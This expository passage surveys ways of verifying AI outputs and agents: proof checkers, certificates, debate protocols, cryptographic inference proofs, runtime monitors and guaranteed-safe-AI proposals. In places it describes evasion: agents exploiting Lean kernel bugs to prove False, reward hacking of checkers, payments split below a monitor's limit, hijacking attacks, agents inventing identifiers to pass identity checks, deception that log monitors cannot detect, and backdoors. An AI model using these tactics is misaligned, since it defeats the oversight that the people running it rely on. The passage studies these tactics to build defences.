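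More bugs came to light in August. The kernel has to decide whether two expressions are equal, and it stored earlier answers to save time. If it had found that a equals b and that b equals c, it also treated a and c as equal, even when testing them directly would have given the opposite answer. Its result could then depend on the order of the comparisons. Lean (2026) credits the discovery to Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent then wrote two different proofs of "False" that exploited the bug. Nanoda rejected both, but it accepted a proof that exploited another bug fixed in the same release.

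Some of the problems lay outside the kernel's own code, in software that must also be trusted however small the kernel is. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt memory, and an attacker could exploit this to prove "False". Older versions of GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic with large numbers, could also produce wrong results.

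In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a very short false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as checked. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces Lean's mistake to a low-level function for cutting pieces out of text, and says the kernel's logic was not at fault. The company found the problem while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

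AI systems helped find several of these bugs. This helps Lean's maintainers, but a model rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof might also learn to exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. A user who doesn't trust the model should therefore run more than one checker on the finished proof, outside the process in which the model's code ran. For such cases, the maintainers recommend combining a tool called comparator, which alone would not have stopped the Collatz proof, with an up-to-date version of nanoda.

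These kernel bugs do limited damage to existing proofs, because anyone can rerun the proofs through the fixed kernel, and those that depended on a bug will fail. Rechecking thousands of written proofs for a common human error would take far longer.

### Whether verified software will become routine

One reason for optimism is that AI is making it easy to write proofs, which used to require rare experts. The developer gasstationmanager, a self-described non-expert, built a library of Lean proofs with AI help and expects experts to do much more (*Updates*, 2026). A model wastes time when it invents a false step, but the kernel rejects the step. To guard against weak and altered theorem statements, the developer proposes keeping the statements in a separate folder and automatically checking that each proof proves exactly what its statement requires. A person then has to read only the statements,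 which are usually much shorter than the proofs.

Lean's developers plan a similar response to the kernel bugs, paying for more testing and more independent checkers. The speed of the July fix suggests that this can work, although it is hard to know how many bugs remain.

Both answers seem right about how much work proofs take, but neither provides the specifications. Two clauses are enough to specify sorting numbers, but nobody has a comparable definition of a good spreadsheet or a helpful booking system. Parts of such systems do have clear requirements, such as never giving two people the same seat. Developers seem more likely to routinely verify these parts than whole applications.

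Verification could spread fastest where a trusted program already exists and people want a faster or safer replacement. The specification is then that both programs must give the same output for every input, so the new program must reproduce any bugs in the old one's output. Even the sorter that might take 77 years could serve as a specification, because nobody would have to run it. An AI could write a fast sorter and prove that its output always matches the slow one's.

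## Models that prove each answer to a verifier

A proof that a sorting program is correct covers every list, but writing one can take a lot of work. Checking only the answers people use is often easier. A *certifying algorithm* returns a certificate with each answer, and a simple verifier checks the two together. The sorter that printed each name's original position worked this way.

Namjoshi and Zuck, in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, show how much work certifying each run can save. Proving that one 1,000-line step of a compiler always works took 10,000 lines of proof and more than a person-year. Making a similar step produce certificates took 200 extra lines and three person-weeks. The verifier depends only on the specification, so it can also check any other program that does the same task. However, the user learns nothing about future runs, and a run whose certificate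 fails leaves the user without a usable answer.

Namjoshi and Zuck call the method "self-certification" because the program justifies its own output. But a separate program checks that justification, so the method is a form of external verification.

### The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159

Suppose an untrusted program claims that 53 is the largest whole number that divides both 212 and 159. Its certificate is the pair of numbers 1 and −1. The verifier makes two checks:

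- 53 divides both numbers, since 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53.
- The certificate combines the two numbers into 53, since 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

The first check shows that 53 is a common divisor. The second shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, which is 53.

No certificate can make the verifier accept a wrong answer. If the program claims 51, the first check fails, because 51 does not divide 212. If it claims 1, the first check succeeds but the second fails for every certificate, because any sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

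### Self-Proving models

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to produce such certificates. They assume that every input has one right answer and that a person has written a verifier V and proved it sound. V receives an input and an answer, may question the model, and then accepts or rejects the answer. V has soundness error s if it accepts each wrong answer with probability at most s, whatever the model replies. A model is *β-Self-Proving* if V accepts its answer with probability at least β for an input drawn at random from a stated distribution.

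Soundness holds for every input and against every model, even one with unlimited computing power and a copy of V's code. β is an average, so a model with β = 0.96 could fail on every input of some rare kind. The user would then see V reject the model's answers to those inputs rather than accept false ones. By contrast, the user of a model that scores 99.8% on a test cannot tell which of its answers are wrong.

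For the greatest common divisor, s is 0. When s is above 0, a user who keeps asking until V accepts gives V more chances to accept a wrong answer. If s is 0.001, the chance that V accepts at least one of 100 wrong answers could be almost 10%.

Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. *Transcript Learning* trains the model to imitate exchanges that V accepted, each with a right answer and a valid certificate. *Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback* needs no such examples. The model writes an answer and a certificate, and training makes that output more likely if V accepts it. A model whose outputs V never accepts would learn nothing this way, so it first needs some Transcript Learning.

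They tested both methods on a transformer with 6.3 million parameters that finds greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000. They also tried a version of Transcript Learning in which the model writes out the first steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for this task, before giving the certificate. The table shows the results on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

| Training | Right answers | Answers V accepted |
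|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | no certificates |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with steps written out | 98.6% | 96.0% |

V accepts only right answers here, so the second model gave a right answer without a valid certificate on 38.5% of the pairs. Most of the answers V rejected from this model were therefore right but had invalid certificates.

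The paper's figures for verifier feedback are not entirely consistent. Its text gives 79.3% instead of 78.3%, and lists the starting point as 40% in one place and 48% in another. Training with verifier feedback took over a month on one graphics processor, while a run with written-out steps took about 75 minutes.

The models did more than carry out the steps they had seen. A model limited to those steps would fail on pairs of numbers for which Euclid's algorithm needs more steps than the training examples showed. Amit and colleagues varied the number of steps shown, and every model proved more answers than a model with this limit could.

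An ordinary program solves this task perfectly, so the experiment is useful only as evidence that a network can learn to prove its answers. Each new task needs its own verifier and, with current methods, its own model. Amit and colleagues note that reinforcement learning with automatic checks has since become common for large language models. Such training raises a model's average performance, but a user gets a guarantee about a particular answer only by running a sound verifier on it.

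### Proofs by question and answer

Some claims have no known short certificate. A route that visits every town on a map exactly once is a short proof that such a route exists, but nobody knows a general way to give a similarly short proof that a map has no such route. An *interactive proof* can establish many such claims. The verifier asks the prover random questions, and if the original claim is false, the prover almost always has to defend another false claim after each question.

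For example, let g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy, and suppose the verifier needs the total of g over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The true total is 0 + 3 + 2 + 6 = 11, but the prover claims 12.

1. The verifier asks for a formula for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The true formula is 5x + 3, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 11. To get 12, the prover has to send a different formula, such as 6x + 3.
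2. The verifier picks a random x, say 10. The prover's formula gives 63, so the prover must now defend the claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 63. The true value is 53.
3. The verifier asks for a formula for g(10, y). The true one is 20 + 13y, but the prover needs values that add up to 63 and sends 25 + 13y.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 7, and computes g(10, 7) = 111 itself. The prover's formula gives 116, so the verifier rejects the claim.

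Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a cheating prover goes undetected only if the verifier happens to pick that point. In practice, both sides work with remainders after division by a large prime. For a similar g with 100 variables, the total has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds. With a prime near 2⁶¹, the verifier accepts a false total with probability below one in 10¹⁶.

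Adi Shamir proved that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, as the survey *State of the Art Report* (2023) recounts. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. The theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power. In the example with 100 variables, an honest prover might have to add up all 2¹⁰⁰ terms.

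The method also requires the verifier to compute g(10, 7), although the original question involved only 0 and 1. The verifier can do this because it has a formula for g. Nobody has such a formula for human judgement, so a different method is needed when the final check is a person's opinion.

### Debate between two AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which one AI system defends a claim, another attacks it, and a person judges. The defender splits its claim into subclaims. The attacker picks one to challenge as false, and the defender splits that one in turn. They continue until the dispute is simple enough for the person to settle directly. A debate about a large change to a program might end with the question of which version of a library is installed.

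This works only if Bob can find the false subclaim. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob can tell that at least one of these subclaims is false, but not which. If he guesses, Alice will probably win. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments* problem in 2020, after it arose in experiments.

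*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob the easier task of only estimating how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She earns more the further off his estimate is, and loses if she gets the direction wrong. If one of the ten ranges contains a hidden factor, Bob can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. One of these estimates is badly wrong, but Alice can't find it either, so she can't gain from it.

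If Alice's claim is true and Bob's estimates are wrong, she can pursue the error from round to round. Eventually Bob must either contradict his earlier estimates or disagree with the person who judges the last subclaim. The proof that she wins needs two assumptions:

- *Provability*: Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly.
- *Stability*: small errors in the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε.

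If either assumption fails, Alice may lose with a true claim, but Bob can still beat false arguments on average, so the method becomes less useful without becoming less safe. Bob's part could still require a lot of computation, because the proven bound contains a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10. The guarantee is also an average over questions, and it assumes that training reaches an equilibrium in which Bob responds well to whatever strategy Alice has adopted. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

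In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) obtain a guarantee for every individual question. Suppose the claim is that most of 99 papers support a statistical method, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 subclaims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he will find a false one at least a quarter of the time. If Alice instead says that only 50 papers support the method, a single error could reverse the conclusion, and Bob wins by pointing this out. Alice therefore has to find an argument with more room for error.

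If Bob has a one in four chance at each of three levels, a false claim has at least a 1 in 64 chance of losing each debate. Running 300 debates would expose it with 99% probability and require 300 human judgements. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything at the lowest level would require almost a million. Li and colleagues prove that, in general, no protocol that can learn about human judgement only by asking questions can need far fewer judgements than debate. A mathematical proof usually fails the test for sensitivity, because one false step can invalidate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to Lean.

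Both protocols assume that the person judges the last subclaim correctly. If the person made mistakes 2% of the time, an honest Alice would lose about six of the 300 debates, so a single loss would no longer show that her claim was false. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies people who make mistakes while checking a model's answer.

Earlier experiments with simpler debates found some improvement in the accuracy of language models acting as judges, but they did not test the theorems about the new protocols. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave training language models with their protocols to future work, and the paper by Li and colleagues is purely theoretical.

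### Proofs of which model ran

A cryptographic proof of inference shows which computation produced an output. The company that runs a model first publishes a *commitment*, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each output, it supplies a proof that the committed model gives that output for that prompt. A proof that reveals nothing else about the weights is a *zero-knowledge* proof. Many of these proofs are sound only against provers with limited computing power, so the trusted base includes cryptographic assumptions.

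If the committed model outputs 51 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, a valid proof shows that the model gave this answer, but not that the answer is correct. In principle, a company could also prove that its model scored 90% on a benchmark by proving each output and the calculation of the score, but that would not show how well the model answers any other question.

Such proofs can still prevent a company from secretly substituting a cheaper model. They can also show that today's answer came from the version a tester sampled, which is the only one that a certificate based on sampling covers.

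The main obstacle is the time needed to generate a proof. *DiFR* (2025) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) report times for two systems on Llama-2, a language model from 2023. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system for proving facts about training, which also requires proving passes through a model.

| System | Parameters | Time to generate a proof |
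|---|---|---|
| General-purpose compiler | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds per token |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds, plus 986 for the commitment |
| zkLLMPoT | 0.125 billion | 16 seconds for 512 tokens, covering only some operations |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, covering only some operations |

These times come from different tests and cover different amounts of work, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Checking a proof is much faster than producing one, and takes 2.4 seconds with zkLLM for the 7-billion-parameter model.

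*DiFR* cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from the larger Llama-2 model would take 18 days, plus 23 days for commitments. This is probably too high, because the company needs to commit to the weights only once, and a single pass over the finished text computes the model's predictions at every position. But even the 13 minutes needed to prove one pass is too slow for most uses, and many current models are far larger.

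*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a check that takes much less computation and reveals only the values along a path through the network. Committing to all the values takes about 6 milliseconds and checking a proof takes 12, but the proof grows from 183 kilobytes to 3.4 megabytes. The guarantee is weaker, because checking one path can miss an error elsewhere in the network. *NanoZK* (2026) instead proves each layer separately, so many machines can share the work.

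### Questions without a known verifier

The verifier for greatest common divisors depends on an exact definition of the right answer. Amit and colleagues extend their framework to tasks with several right answers and to answers that are nearly right, but someone still has to define which answers are acceptable. Namjoshi and Zuck leave open how to certify machine-learning models for tasks whose specification is imprecise or incomplete.

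One option is to train the verifier too, as *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) does. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies trained verifiers that accept no false reasoning on most problems from a given distribution. This guarantee is again an average, so a user can't tell whether a particular problem is an exception. The guarantee also requires an agreed standard for which reasoning is correct.

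Debate requires less formal specification, because a person can judge the last subclaim. But the two sides still need to agree on how the subclaims determine the conclusion, such as by accepting what most papers find. Suppose someone asks a model whether an elderly parent should move into a care home. A verifier could check the fee arithmetic, and a debate might settle whether a particular home has enough staff. But nobody has a formal rule for weighing cost and safety against the parent's wish to stay at home, so no known certificate could show that "yes" is the right answer.

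## Checking an agent's actions against a written policy

A family that lets an AI agent arrange a parent's move into a care home can require it never to sign a contract or pay a deposit without asking them, even though no certificate could show that the parent should move. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as programs that send emails or make payments.

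In *runtime enforcement*, a program called a *monitor* checks each action the agent proposes against a formal policy before the action takes effect. If the action would break the policy, the monitor blocks it or stops the agent. The valve's limiter was a very simple monitor because it treated each number separately. Policies for agents often also depend on what happened earlier in the run.

### Safety and liveness

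A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens. Any run that violates it does so within a finite number of steps, and no later step can repair the violation. An example is "Never send a message after reading a confidential file". To enforce it, a monitor only has to record when the agent first reads such a file and block every message after that.

A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as "the agent eventually pays every valid invoice". No finite run violates this property, because the agent could still pay later.

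Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), proved that a monitor that can only observe a run and halt it can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor can't enforce the rule that the agent must eventually pay each invoice, because halting the agent at any step may stop it just before it pays, while never halting it allows a run in which the invoice stays unpaid forever.

Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property, since an invoice that is still unpaid after 30 days is a definite violation. But the monitor can't enforce the rule, because halting the agent on day 30 doesn't pay the invoice. Schneider notes that this kind of monitor can't enforce some safety properties. A monitor that could also make payments could enforce the deadline and even some liveness properties.

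Other policies concern how different possible runs compare. For example, whether an agent's messages reveal a secret depends on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, which a single run doesn't show. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter policy, such as the ban on messages after reading a file, but it will then block harmless messages too.

### A purchasing agent with a 500-pound limit

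Suppose a company gives a purchasing agent the rule "no payment above £500 without approval". The simplest monitor reads the amount of each proposed payment. If it exceeds £500, the monitor checks for an approval in a database that the agent can't edit, and blocks the payment if there is none.

Suppose the agent wants to buy a laptop for £1,200, and the supplier accepts three payments of £400. Each payment is below the limit, so the monitor allows all three and the company spends £1,200 without approval. The agent may simply be following the supplier's payment plan, without intending to evade the rule, but attackers can also exploit this weakness. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study called STAC, in which attacks built from individually harmless tool calls succeeded more than 90% of the time.

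The company needs a rule about totals. For a proposed payment of a pounds, let S be the sum of all unapproved payments to the same supplier in the previous 30 days. The monitor allows the payment without approval only if

a + S ≤ 500

The first £400 passes, since S is 0. For the second, a + S is 800, so the monitor blocks it until somebody approves it.

This check guarantees that unapproved payments to one supplier total at most £500 in any 30-day period. When the monitor allowed the last unapproved payment in the period, S included every earlier one in that period, so the total was at most £500. The monitor must finish recording one payment before it checks the next. Otherwise, two payments of £400 that arrive together could both pass with S equal to 0.

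The specification gap remains because an agent could split an order between two suppliers. A limit on the total across all suppliers would prevent this, but it would also delay the sixth routine order of £100 in a month.

Some policy languages can't express the rule about totals. Basic temporal logic can state that one event must come before another, but *SoK* (2026), an overview of formal methods for checking information, points out that it can't add up numbers. Metric first-order temporal logic with sums is a suitable alternative, and it can refer to the data in past events and the time between them. *VIGIL* (2026) describes another policy language that covers the whole run. The *VIGIL* monitor turns each decision into a query for a solver, which also identifies the tool call that broke the policy.

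A monitor that acts before a tool runs can't use the tool's result. For this reason, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) restricts its rules to the outputs of earlier calls, so a rule against opening infected attachments would need a separate scan first.

The £500 guarantee also relies on the environment assumption that the agent has no other way to pay, such as a card saved in its browser. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, so the assumption that the models could affect only test systems was false.

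### Shields computed in advance

A monitor can always block a payment at the last moment, but a controller for a physical process may have no safe action left by then. Suppose a tank has a capacity of 100 litres, and its inlet valve, once open, stays open for three seconds and lets in up to 3 litres per second. A monitor that checked only one second ahead would let the controller open the valve at 97 litres, and the tank could overflow within two seconds.

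*Shielding* avoids this in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Alshiekh and colleagues describe the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). It requires a model of the environment that covers everything relevant to safety. For the tank, a state of the model consists of the water level and the time for which the valve must stay open. The shield's designer can compute the safe actions before the controller runs:

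1. Start with every state in which the tank is not overflowing.
2. Remove each state from which no available action is certain to lead to another state on the list, whatever the inflow.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

In each remaining state, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another remaining state. It lets the controller open the valve only at 91 litres or less, because three seconds of inflow can add 9 litres. The shield can give the learning program a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one.

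In the experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), only the shielded programs never violated the safety specification. They also often learned faster, because they didn't have to discover the dangers by trial and error. But the guarantee depends on the model being accurate, so the tank can still overflow if the real valve sometimes sticks open for a fourth second.

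*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model automatically for small grid worlds, which are themselves simple programs. Nobody has a comparable model of everything an agent might encounter on the internet, let alone in the physical world. Monitors for language-model agents mostly check proposed actions against rules instead, without computing where those actions could lead.

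### Rules written by people and by language models

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. The paper tests the language on household, coding and driving agents.

The household agent had 12 rules to cover 250 hazardous tasks. One rule stops the agent from pouring liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of objects that can safely get wet, so it can water a plant but can't pour water on a laptop. Without the rules, the agent carried out 78.57% of the tasks that involved breaking or dropping things and 68.75% of those involving property damage. With them, it carried out no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from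 58.62% to 54.26%.

The results for the coding agent were less clear. It tried to run 422 programs in response to risky requests, and the hand-written rules flagged 333. Another 58 lacked the requested flaw. Excluding those 58, the rules caught about 91%. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless. The rules were weakest on side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak information indirectly, for example through timing. They flagged only three of the 25 programs in that category.

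Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write rules. For the household agent, they report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, which would mean the rules missed 29% of the hazards, but elsewhere the paper gives 95.56% as the share of hazards caught. One of o1's rules banned all pouring, and another did not flag heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. In driving, o1's rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while the hand-written rules prevented them in all eight.

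*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a formal proof. A language model turns a request in plain English into a Python function that allows or denies an action, and a set of conditions the function must satisfy. After automatic tests, a verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. At run time, a language model reads the agent's data and fills in the function's inputs.

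The VeriGuard paper tests its defence against attacks that try to hijack an agent, for instance through instructions hidden in a document. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, attacks succeeded 51.9% of the time without a defence and never with VeriGuard. The share of tasks the agent completed also rose, from 42.1% to 63.3%. With Claude Sonnet 4, VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate from 49.9% to zero, but the share of tasks completed fell from 89.0% to 85.1%.

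The formal proof probably contributes little to VeriGuard's success in stopping attacks. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack rate reached zero before they added the proof. A simpler defence that asked a language model whether each action complied with the policy also stopped every attack, although the agent completed fewer tasks.

How the monitor responds to a violation made a large difference. The table gives average results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

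| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Ask the agent for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Ask for a new plan and block the offending call | 0% | 63.3% |

VeriGuard's proof covers the Python function but not the language model that supplies its inputs. Suppose the function correctly enforces the £500 limit, but the language model reads a £5,000 invoice as £500. The function then allows the payment, and the proof is still valid. A monitor that takes the amount directly from the payment call avoids this problem. Miculicich and colleagues also acknowledge that a person must check whether the generated conditions match what the user meant.

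Such checks matter because language models still make many mistakes when translating requirements into formal languages. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) identify specification as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

### What happens after the monitor blocks an action

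*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) presents four checks for an agent that handles airline bookings. The booking tools carried out any well-formed request, even one that broke the airline's policy. In 78% of the agent's failures, the database ended up wrong without any error message. The checks are short programs that read the database before each change, and one of them blocks cancellations that the fare rules don't allow.

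With the checks, GPT-4o mini's share of successful attempts rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a repeat with new random seeds. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test, and the confidence interval for the gain starts at just 0.4 percentage points. In one task, the user lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the checks succeeded in all 16 attempts because the checks rely on the database, not the user's story. Agents without the checks succeeded at most once in 16 attempts.

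A formal check can still encode the wrong rule. Reddy and colleagues' first check blocked 161 cancellations, all of them real violations, but only two of the 42 baggage changes blocked by another check were violations. Their software also allows an action if the check crashes. This prevents a bug from blocking valid requests, but it can also let a violation through. For payments, it would be safer to block the action, as the valve's limiter sends 0 when it gets no usable number.

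Blocking a forbidden action doesn't ensure that the agent finds a permitted one. In one airline task, the agent kept proposing changes that the checks blocked and never completed the task. Sah (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, found this problem on a much larger scale with two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The monitor blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. After a block, they recovered at most 21% of the time. They often invented user identifiers to get past a required identity check. A purchasing monitor should therefore look up each approval itself and never accept an approval number from the agent.

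The two studies don't contradict each other, since they used different models and rules, and Sah counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. Neither result is a good guide to how much a monitor will reduce an agent's usefulness in general. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims, each of which rests on one or two studies.

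### Runs that leave the same record

Suppose the purchasing agent pays a £300 invoice for chairs. The invoice could be genuine or a perfect forgery. The agent would read the same text and make the same payment in either case, so the logs would be identical, but only paying the genuine invoice would serve the company's goal.

A monitor that reads only the logs must give both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. Li and colleagues prove this limit as Proposition 1 of *The Ineliminable Anchor*, and their coding agent with the misleading alias illustrated it.

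Extra information can solve the problem, such as a delivery note from the company's own warehouse that would distinguish the genuine invoice from the forged one. In general, a monitor that also receives information Z can be right about every run if no two possible runs have the same record and the same Z but differ in whether the agent kept to its goal. This condition guarantees that a correct rule exists, but not that anyone can compute it.

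The same argument applies to deception, which Li and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose the agent tells its manager that a supplier has promised delivery by Friday, when the supplier's email gave no date. A phone call to the supplier would show that the statement is false, but not whether the agent misread the email or meant to mislead the manager. If both explanations fit the same log, no monitor of that log can always tell which is true. Asking the agent for its reasons adds to the log, but a deceptive agent can give the same answer as an honest one.

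The proposition doesn't prove that such pairs of runs exist, and Li and colleagues stress that somebody has to establish this for each deployment. The backdoored classifiers of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues are one clear case. Until somebody uses the trigger, a backdoored classifier can give exactly the same answers as a clean one, so a log of those answers can't distinguish them. A monitor that also reads a model's weights or internal activity has more information, but it can identify every deception only if that information always differs between honest and deceptive runs. Nobody has shown this for a language model.

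The proposition rules out only a monitor that is always right, so one that usually detects deception is still possible. Many useful policies also don't depend on the agent's intention. The monitor with the rule about totals blocks the second £400 payment whether the agent is evading the limit or following the supplier's payment plan. Intention matters more for harm that no rule covers. For example, an agent could choose a slightly worse supplier every month and always stay within the limit.

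## Proposals to guarantee safety in the physical world

A monitor can enforce a spending limit because the amount appears in each proposed payment. A rule such as "never injure anyone" is harder to enforce because a verifier must predict an action's consequences to check the rule in advance.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose making that prediction an explicit part of the proof. They argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in AI systems that could do great harm.

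### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposed guarantee has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI controller decides which electric cars to charge on a street of 40 homes, and the street's transformer can supply 200 kilowatts (kW).

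- **World model:** each home uses between 0 and 3 kW for everything except charging, and each charger uses 7 kW when it is on.
- **Specification:** the total load never exceeds 200 kW.
- **Verifier:** a program confirms that the controller never turns on more than 11 chargers. The load is then at most 40 × 3 + 11 × 7 = 197 kW.

The proof covers every pattern of use within the stated range, so it doesn't need to predict when anyone will cook dinner. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way because they doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable. This approach can leave capacity unused. When the homes together use only 40 kW, 22 chargers could run safely, but the controller still runs at most 11.

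The verifier can check each decision as the controller makes it, much as the limiter checked each valve setting. The controller could therefore be a neural network far too large for current tools to verify.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked, regardless of how hard they are to build. The table gives three levels from each scale.

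| Part | A weak option | An intermediate option | The strongest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can interpret | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: people judge safety by intuition | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
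| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 8: a search with a known limit on what it has left unchecked | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" considers a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee. But even a level 10 proof would be of little use with a level 1 world model, because the proof would apply only to the simulator.

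Some claims, such as that the limiter keeps the valve within its range, can be proved without a world model, but proving that the tank never overflows requires one because overflow depends on the inflow.

### Adding the chance that the model is wrong

The proof for the street no longer applies if the homes together use more than 120 kW, perhaps because several families have installed electric heating. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for such errors. If the model has a probability of at most ε of going wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far, it stays right for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A property proved in the model then holds in the real world with at least that probability.

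The proof may itself allow a small chance of failure, δ. A real failure can happen only if the model goes wrong or the system fails while the model is right, so:

chance of failure ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ + δ

Suppose the controller makes one decision a minute, or 1,440 a day. The proof allows for chargers that ignore commands, and bounds the chance of an overload at one in a million per day. If ε is one in 100,000, the daily bound becomes:

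1 − (0.99999)¹⁴⁴⁰ + 0.000001 ≈ 1.43%

The proof alone would allow an average of one overload every 2,700 years, but the combined bound allows about five a year. Almost all of the combined bound comes from the model, so even if the proof were perfect (δ = 0), the bound would still be 1.43%.

To reduce the model's share to one in a million per day, ε would have to be about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. By the 3/n rule for tests without a failure, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 million days of observation without a model error, which is 8,200 years on one street or one year on 8,200 similar streets.

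The combined bound may be far too pessimistic, since the homes can exceed 120 kW without causing an overload if few cars are charging. Engineers can also make the model less likely to be wrong by widening its ranges. If the model allows each home to use up to 4 kW, the proof covers more situations, but the controller can run only five chargers.

Another option is to measure the homes' use and turn off the chargers whenever it exceeds 120 kW. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring, with a trustworthy backup for systems that can't simply stop, such as the controller of a moving car.

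An error present from the start is harder to deal with. If there is a 1% chance that the records are wrong and the transformer can supply only 150 kW, the bound can't fall below 1%, even if it covers only a single minute.

Past error rates can also be misleading, because deploying an AI system can change the conditions it operates in. For example, a controller that makes electricity cheaper at 2 a.m. may lead families to run their washing machines then too. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, so an ε measured before deployment may be too low afterwards.

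### Machines that won't run without a proof

Two of the 17 researchers had already made a stronger claim. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof is the only guaranteed way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI).

In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, powerful computers would have hardware that runs software only after checking a proof that it meets certain specifications. A global standard would require all manufacturers to build such hardware. Drones and factory machines would have similar controls. The two authors expect most of the approved software to be ordinary code, because the inner workings of language models seem too messy to verify. Neural networks would help discover the algorithms and write the proofs.

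They apply the plan to a scenario in which a terrorist group uses AI to design and spread a virus. Software for designing molecules would reject any design that wasn't "provably safe for humans", and DNA synthesis machines and drones wouldn't operate without a proof of safety. They believe this infrastructure could stop the attack at every stage.

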